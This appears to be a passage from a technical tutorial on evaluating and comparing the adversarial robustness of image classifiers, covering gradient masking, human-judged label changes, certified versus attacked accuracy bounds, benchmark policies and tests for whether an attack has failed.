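Schott and colleagues released the model and invited others to attack it. They also reported that a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results are little evidence of whether the approach would work on photographs.

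### Moving epsilon from 0.3 to 0.35

The adversarially trained network is more accurate than Binary ABS at ε = 0.3 but less accurate at 0.35. Its accuracy falls to 50% at its median distance of 0.34, while Binary ABS doesn't fall to that level until 0.44.

The network therefore loses 38 points between ε = 0.30 and ε = 0.34. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained several networks of the same design with different values of ε and attacked them with PGD. The table sets their results beside those for Binary ABS, which come from Schott and colleagues:

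| Model | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.4 | 93% | 90% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 60% |

The sharp drop comes just beyond the ε used in training. A supporter of adversarial training could answer Schott and colleagues by training at 0.4, which puts the network ahead of Binary ABS again at both limits. The reversal at 0.35 holds for that network, but it isn't evidence that either method is better.

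The same choice affects another claim by Schott and colleagues, that the adversarially trained network does not do much better than simple rounding. The network and the CNN with rounding have the same median distance, 0.34, but at ε = 0.3 the network's accuracy is 88% and the CNN's is 64%.

### Thresholds that networks learn

Mądry and colleagues found the cause of the sharp drop by looking at the network's weights. The first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. In an ordinarily trained network, all of them contribute to the output. After adversarial training, only three do, and each has a single non-zero weight. Each of these three filters computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x separately, instead of combining neighbouring pixels. The result is zero until the pixel is bright enough and rises steadily after that.

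Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for the three filters:

- 0.6 · ReLU(x − 0.3)
- 1.34 · ReLU(x − 0.3)
- 0.86 · ReLU(x − 0.7)

If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, all three filters still output 0, but at 0.4 the second filter outputs 0.134. The background of an MNIST digit consists of hundreds of black pixels, all of which can affect these filters once ε exceeds 0.3, but not before. The network has learned a softer version of rounding, with thresholds that the training attack could not cross.

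Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the network on every test image. Thresholds at the input are evidently not enough, and the later layers have to fit them too. The CNN with rounding did better, perhaps because its designers trained it on rounded images. Rounding also blocks small changes to white pixels, which the learned filters let through.

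### The same thresholds mask gradients in L2

PGD works normally on this network under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The large filters stay off for black pixels and on for white ones, so the loss is smooth, though rather flat. An L2 attacker can raise a few black pixels far above 0.3 and switch the filters on. But each large filter has zero slope at a black pixel, so the gradient contains almost no information about which pixels to choose. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found that it rises in steps.

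They trained networks of this design against different norms and attacked each one in L2 at ε = 2, using 1,000 test images:

| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

The network trained against L-infinity changes appears to be the most robust of the three to L2 changes when PGD is the only attack. Its accuracy is 11.3% when every attack is counted, hardly more than the undefended network's, while the network trained against L2 changes has 71.8%. PGD used 100 steps and 40 random starts, so adding more of either would probably not have corrected the ranking.

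All three networks are differentiable in the ordinary sense, so whether a gradient is usable depends on the threat model as well as the network. A tester who has checked the gradient under L-infinity needs to check it again under L2. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) supports the explanation, reporting a strong correlation between threshold filters in MNIST networks and weakness to label-only attacks in L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels).

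Masking also affects training. Under L2 PGD, the L-infinity network has 78.1% accuracy, while the network trained against L2 PGD has 74.7%. Training against L2 PGD would therefore have reached a lower loss if it had learned the thresholds. It happened to produce a network that is far more robust, although it scores worse under L2 PGD.

Networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together learned the thresholds, which gave them real robustness under L-infinity but masked their gradients under L1 and L2. The best of them kept 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three norms. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified training to several norms, though both require a lot of computation. They also argue against abandoning MNIST as a benchmark, because the failure to resist all three types of attack at once on such simple images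 is informative.

### Changes that alter the digit

Measuring robust accuracy assumes that no change within ε turns the image into a different digit. On MNIST, that assumption can fail for values of ε that researchers use. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A model that still classifies the image as a 3 passes a standard robustness test, even though people would see a 5.

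To measure how often this happens, they started from 100 random test images. For each one, they took training images of a different digit, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly, and picked a close match. They then moved the original image towards this match as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

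| Limit | Automatic changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The same people agreed almost perfectly on the unmodified digits, so the new labels don't come from careless labelling.

A classifier that always agreed with most people would label the successful images with the new digit, and a standard test would count those answers as errors. Its measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 could therefore be at most 79% on the automatic sample and 74% on the edited one, and at ε = 0.4 at most 12% on the edited images. The samples are small, so each figure could be off by around ten points, but the limit at ε = 0.4 is still far below the accuracies that networks reach.

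A certified network from 2019 has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the labels people gave 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 edited images, it agreed with people on only 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer even when the changes turn the image into a different digit.

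Tramèr and colleagues ran the same test on ABS and Binary ABS, using only the images on which people had changed their answer. At ε = 0.3, Binary ABS matched the new label on none of these images, ABS on 14%, and an undefended network on 33%. At ε = 0.4, Binary ABS has a reported robust accuracy of 60%, but it matched the new label on 8% of these images, compared with 51% for the undefended network. The 8% can't replace the 60%, because these images were selected for having a changed digit. But it suggests that the 60% includes some images on which Binary ABS should have changed its prediction.

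Schott and colleagues reported that the smallest adversarial examples for ABS often lie near the point where people would also hesitate between two digits. They based this on L2 changes, which they judged by eye. Their description conflicts with the human study, which found that under L-infinity changes both versions of ABS often keep the original answer well past that point.

A network can learn to keep the same prediction under such large changes because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so crude features predict the label well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8, and L-infinity changes of up to 0.4 hardly change that number. People don't recognise an 8 this way. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, high robust accuracy at large ε became harder to reach, and the networks'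 labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an undefended network's did.

The highest MNIST scores are above the 79% that a perfectly human-like classifier could have reached on the automatic sample in the human study. By 2019, the best certified network in the comparison with tree ensembles had a guaranteed accuracy of 92.0% at ε = 0.3, and by August 2021 attacks had reduced the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.00%. An improvement from 92% to 94% at this limit would show that a network keeps its answer on more images when they are perturbed, but the perturbation might have changed the correct answer for some of those additional images.

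The usual limits cause less trouble for L0 changes on MNIST and for L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. The successful L0 changes altered 26 pixels on average, about twice the limit of 12 that Schott and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that L-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. But some defences aim for 32/255, where the same problem is likely to appear.

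### Claims that cannot be true

MNIST's simplicity also makes some errors easy to catch from a paper's own figures. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes, without naming them, two defences that a leading security conference accepted in 2023 and 2024.

The claimed accuracy of the 2024 defence on MNIST was more than 60% under L-infinity changes of up to 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. Any single answer is then right for only about one image in ten, so no model can keep more than about 10% accuracy.

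The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. The designers explained that their defence removes noise from its input. Carlini points out that an "attack" that returns the image unchanged would have been stronger than theirs.

Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of the evaluation code. The code had applied BPDA to the preprocessing step. He removed this substitute gradient so that the attack used the real one, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then added a component that rounds pixel values to a certain number of decimals. The code now needed a substitute gradient but had none, and adding one broke the defence again. A third version failed after he disabled one more line.

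Using a substitute gradient can weaken an attack if the model's real gradient works, but omitting it can disable the attack if the model rounds values. The code may not show which case applies, so it is safer to run the attack with and without the substitute and keep the lower accuracy.

The 2023 defence paper claimed that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time with changes of up to 2.5 per pixel. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 lets the attacker swap any image for any other. The same paper claimed robustness against an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the image, which fully contains almost every MNIST digit. Reviewers could have rejected both claims from the plots, without running any code.

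## Deciding whether two robustness results can be compared

Suppose one paper reports 70% robust accuracy for a network that rounds its inputs, and another reports 62% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. The rounding network may be more robust, or the attack on it may have missed more adversarial examples. Before judging the attacks, a reader should check that both figures measure the same thing.

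### Matching the task

Both results must come from the same dataset with the same classes. A score of 60% is much less impressive with two classes than with ten, because guessing between two classes gives 50%.

The number of test images also matters. Attacks are slow, so many papers use a small sample. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) used 100 images per model. At a robust accuracy near 50%, an estimate from 100 images can easily be off by 10 points in either direction. If both models are tested on the same 100 images, it's better to count the images on which their results differ. Suppose only model A withstands the attack on nine images and only model B on four. A leads by 5 points, but 13 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

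Readers need to know the norm and the pixel scale to interpret ε. Many programs rescale pixels before passing them to the network. If a program divides every pixel by 0.25, an ε of 0.1 measured after that step corresponds to a change of 0.025 in the original image.

The attacker's knowledge must match as well, and the term "white-box" doesn't fully specify it. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small secret from a white-box attacker if the secret is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out from queries. Fresh random noise for every prediction qualifies, but a secret rounding threshold would not, because an attacker could find it by slowly brightening one pixel until the scores jump.

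Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Some require the model to have classified the original image correctly, while others count any change of label. If the model misclassified the original image, a change of label may correct the error.

This is enough to compare two finished models, but comparing two training methods also requires the same network and training data. Croce and colleagues mark the RobustBench entries that used extra training data, because it gives a clear advantage. In their 2021 CIFAR-10 ranking, one paper held first place with 66.56% robust accuracy for a network trained on extra data, and third with 64.58% for a network of a different size trained without it.

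### When the bounds prove a ranking

Let U be the upper bound on robust accuracy from an attack and L the certified lower bound. An exact method makes the two equal. Model A is certainly more robust than model B on the test images if

L_A > U_B

For example, suppose the rounding network has a certified accuracy of 55% and an attacked accuracy of 70%, while the other network has 40% and 52%. Since 55 is greater than 52, the rounding network is more robust by at least 3 points. If the second network's attacked accuracy were 62% instead, the ranges 55–70% and 40–62% would overlap. The true difference could then be anything from 7 points in favour of the second network to 30 points in favour of the first, so the results would not establish which is more robust.

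When one network's certified accuracy is lower than another's accuracy under attack, the comparison doesn't show which network is more robust, because the certified figure may be too low and the attacked figure too high. The first network's certified 55% and the second's 62% under attack therefore don't show that the second is better.

If no one has certified a model's robustness, its lower bound L is 0, and no attack result can prove it more robust than another model. Attacks can still prove it less robust than a certified model. Most published comparisons involving a non-differentiable model use two upper bounds, so the reader has to judge how far each bound is from the model's true robustness.

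### The attack gap

Write R for true robust accuracy, R̂ for the accuracy an attack reports and g for the attack gap. Then

R̂ = R + g, with g ≥ 0

and for two models

R̂_A − R̂_B = (R_A − R_B) + (g_A − g_B)

The reported difference is the true difference plus the difference in gaps. In the opening example, the rounding network leads by 8 points, but the same reported figures could appear whether it is better or worse than the other network. Suppose the other network's gap is 2 points, so its true accuracy is 60%. If the rounding network's gap is 5 points, its true accuracy is 65% and it is better. If its gap is 20 points, its true accuracy is 50% and it is worse.

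Gradients don't appear in the formula, but differentiability matters because a missing gradient usually increases the gap g by an unknown amount. However, even without a gradient, a tree ensemble with an exact result has a gap of zero, while a fully differentiable network can have a gap of more than 80 points if its gradient is misleading.

A non-differentiable model is likely to have a larger gap between its reported and true accuracy than a differentiable one. If it scores higher, its lead may come from that larger gap. If it scores lower despite the larger gap, the true difference is bigger than the reported one. For example, if the non-differentiable model scores 50% with a gap of 20 points and the differentiable model scores 62% with a gap of 2 points, their true accuracies are 30% and 60%, so the true difference is 30 points rather than 12.

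Applying the formula can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, the k-winners-take-all defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%, 5.4 points above the 47.04% claimed for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The lowest figures from later tests were 7.40% and 44.04%, so the original gaps were at least 45.0 and 3.0 points, and the defence's 5.4-point lead becomes a 36.6-point deficit. The later figures are also upper bounds, but the original ranking could be right only if 44.04% still overstates the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by more than 36 points.

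### Why the same attack can be unfair

Running the same attack on both models is a controlled experiment only if the attack has the same gap on both. PGD may have a gap of 2 points on a smooth network and 60 on one that rounds. Boundary Attack can bias the comparison the other way, as the MNIST results showed. Each model should therefore be tested with the strongest attack known for it, even if the two attacks are entirely different.

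The tester should also run several attacks on the model and combine the results image by image. Suppose attack P fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack Q fools it on images 3 to 7. Separately, the attacks leave accuracy at 60% and 50%. But the model withstands both attacks only on images 8, 9 and 10, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%. Reporting the average, or only the result of the stronger attack, would ignore failures the tester has already found.

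Because every extra attack can only lower a score, the model that people have attacked more will look worse, which usually favours new designs. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues have been standard targets for years, and by 2021 the best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 or 0.04 points. Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks already overfit to these models. A new non-differentiable design may have been attacked only by its own designers, for a few weeks. The remedy is to spend more effort attacking the new model, since weakening the attack on the old one would add a second error.

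Against the k-winners-take-all defence, the Square Attack in AutoAttack had lowered the accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and this simple change gave the 7.40%.

### Excluding difficult models or attacking them individually

RobustBench avoids models whose gap is hard to control. It refuses three kinds:

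- **Models with zero input gradients in general.** A substitute gradient can work, but someone has to choose it for each model, so it "can hardly be standardized". Croce and colleagues also knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that had competitive robustness.
- **Models with random predictions.** Averaging gradients over many runs is not always enough. The label for a given image may also change from run to run, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
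- **Models with an optimisation loop in prediction.** Differentiating through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and testers usually need hand-crafted losses.

They value reliable evaluation over accepting every defence. They admit that the exclusions could bias the ranking, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests appear. As of May 2026, all three still appeared on the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

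The reasons for this policy are mainly practical. By 2021 the project had evaluated more than 120 models, and it would be hard to design a new attack for each. A ranking also attracts entries designed to score well. Croce and colleagues point to an earlier contest whose organisers had described a trivial defence that defeats gradient attacks and some black-box ones.

The alternative is to admit any model and demand adaptive attacks, which are designed for that model. The main argument for this, from Carlini and colleagues, is that researchers tuned all existing attacks and settings against existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work poorly on a new defence. Excluding three kinds of model doesn't remove this problem, because AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all network, which obeyed all three rules.

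*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work the open policy takes. For each of thirteen defences, the researchers looked in the defence's paper for reasons it might fail, wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise, chose a way to minimise it, and repeated these steps as they learned from failed attempts. They published the results for every defence they had selected, so the sample wasn't limited to the ones they broke.

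An open ranking is not much use without that work. RobustML, a site that collected claims about any defence, ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers, who according to Croce and colleagues submitted too few evaluations. They also note that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which accepted all kinds of model, in a few cases suggested more robustness than the original papers had claimed.

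RobustBench achieves its reliability partly by excluding unusual designs such as spiking networks, decision trees and logic gate networks, even when their results are better established than those of the models it accepts. The zero-gradient rule would exclude the boosted trees for CIFAR-10, although their robust accuracy of 25.3% at ε = 8/255 is exact rather than estimated from attacks. They would have ranked far below the leaders. The exclusions may also do indirect harm, because if researchers develop their attacks on the models RobustBench offers, attacks on other designs will probably improve more slowly. In 2021, all the models it offered for download were variations of two related network designs, ResNet and WideResNet.

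The restrictions are sensible for a table of a hundred models. But someone who must choose between two models can't exclude either, so they need the adaptive attacks and a way to tell whether those attacks were any good.

### Planting adversarial examples to test an attack

One way to test an attack is to run it on a model that is known to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself. For each test image, the procedure is:

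1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and one or more points exactly ε away.
2. Run all of them through the defended model up to its last layer, and record the outputs, which are called features.
3. Train a new last layer that answers 0 for the image and the inside points, and 1 for the points at distance ε. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class model.
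5. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries.

Every point at distance ε is now an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 95%, and it should also be well above the success rate of the random points.

For example, we can run this test on the two-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs, using the image (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.15. The inside points, drawn from within ε/2 of the image, all round to (1, 0). The point (0.45, 0.35) is at distance ε and rounds to (0, 0), so a new last layer can separate it from the inside points using the first rounded pixel. PGD from the original image gets a zero gradient, so it doesn't move and fails the test. With a straight-through gradient, it darkens the first pixel and passes.

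But a random point in the region also succeeds one time in six, so 40 random points would find an error 99.9% of the time. This version of the test is so easy that passing it doesn't show the attack is better than luck. A tester can usually make it harder by adding inside points or moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version gives both a near-perfect score and a clear lead over random points, the attack is suspect.

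They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. One of these attacks scored 4%. Its code let the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, keep updating during the attack. Freezing these layers and running PGD for 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

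Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation code moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, which corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't reveal this bug because the planted model classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, as four of the improved attacks that broke defences also failed it. Their results were valid upper bounds, but probably not the lowest possible.

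The test needs no gradient and works with any kind of attack, so it suits score-based and decision-based attacks on non-differentiable models. It mainly requires a last layer that the tester can retrain. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble and to a network that picks the nearest of several stored class vectors. They warn that adapting it may be hard or impossible for models such as ABS, which compare likelihoods under generative models. They didn't try it on tree ensembles, but it should work on them because an ensemble's score is a weighted sum over the leaves that the input reaches, and a tester could retrain the weights.

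If no pixel in a rounded MNIST image is close enough to its threshold to flip, every permitted image gives the same features. The tester has to skip the original image in step 3, but it needs no attack because the model's answer can't change within ε.

### Indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the run of the attack itself. They propose six indicators:

| Indicator | What the tester finds | Remedy |
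|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The input gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | A substitute gradient |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more on average over 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Gradients averaged over many runs or noisy copies |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | Keep the best point found |
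| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model but not the real one | A better stand-in |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image by any amount | A different loss |

The tester checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on about ten images before running the full attack, because a fault in either would waste the whole run. Pintor and colleagues found the silent success error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

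Their test of a defence based on JPEG compression shows how the indicators lead to a better attack. The defence's designers had computed adversarial examples on the network without the compression step. In the new test, this approach left accuracy at 74%, and two automatic attacks transferred in the same way left it at 51% and 70%. The transfer-failure indicator was active in all three cases. PGD with substitute gradients for the compression and for another masking layer then lowered accuracy to 1%. For the k-winners-take-all defence, averaging over 2,000 noisy copies and fixing the other faults lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators were still active, so a better attack could probably lower it further.

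Six recent robust models also triggered the last indicator, on between two and ten of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well within ε. One of the six models came from a research group whose RobustBench entries lost at most 0.06 points when the group added another attack to AutoAttack. The added attack also relied on gradients, so it could share a fault, but these results show no sign of a gap large enough to change most rankings.

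The indicators are designed for gradient attacks, not for checking whether HopSkipJump or Square Attack has converged. On a model with rounded inputs, the first indicator will be active immediately. After adding a substitute gradient, the tester can use the others to check the repaired attack. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still exist even if no indicator is active.

### Scoring the attacks with AttackBench

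*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the model, forwards or backwards. For every image, it records the smallest adversarial change that any attack found. Together these changes form a hypothetical best attack, and each real attack gets an "optimality" score for how close it comes to that best attack.

If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best attack leaves 0% accuracy, and S is the area under the curve of accuracy against ε up to that limit, then

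optimality = (ρε₀ − S_attack) / (ρε₀ − S_best)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, the full rectangle has an area of 0.09. If the best attack leaves an area of 0.02 under its curve and the tested attack leaves 0.03, the tested attack's optimality is 0.06/0.07, or 86%. The final score is the average optimality over several models.

The top score for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 was 97.6%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which is another reason to combine attacks image by image.

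Differences between implementations of the same attack matter more for comparing papers. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. On ImageNet under L-infinity, two versions of APGD scored 97% and 39.1%, apparently because they used different losses. APGD results in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different strength.

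Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that comparisons across papers are unreliable. They blame mismatched models and measures, library code that nobody checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. Some papers report a success rate at one ε and others a median distance, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

AttackBench covers only gradient attacks so far, although Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free ones. This limits its use for non-differentiable models, because its optimality score compares each attack with the best of the attacks tested. If a model's gradient is zero, all of these attacks may fail, and an attack could still score close to 100% while missing nearly every adversarial example.

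### A 92% score on two digits

*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) describes a network of about 5,000 parameters whose layers a person can inspect. Without any adversarial training, it keeps about 92% accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps at most 88.00% at the same ε, so the small network seems more robust.

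However, the 92% covers only two digits, 3 and 5. Satkiewicz chose them because models under attack often confuse them, and suggests that the pair might be harder than all of MNIST. In the paper's appendix, a larger version of the network for all ten digits keeps about 80%, which is evidence against this. The two versions differ in design, so the result doesn't settle which task is harder, but 80% is the figure to compare with 88.00%.

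A footnote in the same paper gives about 94% as the best *certified* accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. This is higher than the ten-digit version's 80%, so the certified network is more robust at this limit, regardless of the attack gap on either.

Most of the two-digit network's robustness comes from its first layer, a smooth form of rounding that treats pixels below 0.365 as off and pixels above 0.556 as on. Satkiewicz reports that this layer raises accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. A threshold gives real protection against L-infinity changes on MNIST, so the result is plausible. The L2 result is more doubtful, because the network kept about 89% accuracy at ε = 1.5 under AutoPGD, which follows gradients, and learned thresholds made gradient attacks fail in L2 on the network of Mądry and colleagues. The paper shows a few images altered by Boundary Attack, but running that attack on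 the whole test set would be a much better check.

### Verdicts on real pairs

The table applies the procedure to pairs from the literature. Figures are robust accuracies unless the table says otherwise.

| Pair | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Satkiewicz on 3s and 5s; adversarially trained network on ten digits; MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92% and 88.00%, both attacked | Not comparable, because the tasks differ |
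| Network of Satkiewicz on ten digits; best certified network; MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 80% attacked; 94% certified | The certified network is more robust (proved) |
| Binary ABS; adversarially trained network; MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77% and 88%, both attacked | The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, since Binary ABS scores lower despite being harder to attack; the order changes at ε = 0.35 |
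| Boosted trees; Croce's network; Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 76.8% exact; 69.3–73.4% | The trees are more robust (proved) |
| Boosted trees; Xiao's network; MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 87.5% exact; 80.7–92.1% | Undecided |
| k-winners-take-all; adversarially trained network; CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Claimed 52.4% and 47.04%; later 7.40% and 44.04% | The claimed ranking is almost certainly wrong |
| 0-1 loss network; smooth network; two CIFAR-10 classes, ε = 0.0625 | 59% and 6%, both under transfer attack | Unsupported, because the attack used a smooth substitute and suits the smooth network better |
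| Spiking networks with parallel and with leaky neurons; CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Attack success 44.7% and 77.2% with HART; 98.6% and 88.4% with a newer attack | The newer attack reverses the ranking |

In one of the two proved rankings, the more robust model is the non-differentiable one, the boosted trees.

### What to report

A reader can make these judgements only if the paper contains the necessary figures. Anyone who publishes a robustness result, above all for a non-differentiable model, should give:

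- the dataset, the classes, the number of test images and how they were chosen
- the norm, ε and the pixel scale on which ε is measured
- what the attacker knows, including anything the defender keeps secret
- clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and the share of images that survive all of them
- the library and version of each attack, with its loss, steps, restarts and query limit
- any substitute gradient or probe size, and the others that the tester tried
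- the share of images with a zero gradient, and whether repeated predictions agree
- the attack's score on planted adversarial examples, beside the score of random points
- certified or exact results where a method exists, with undecided images counted separately
- the trained model and the attack code, so that other people can try to lower the figure.
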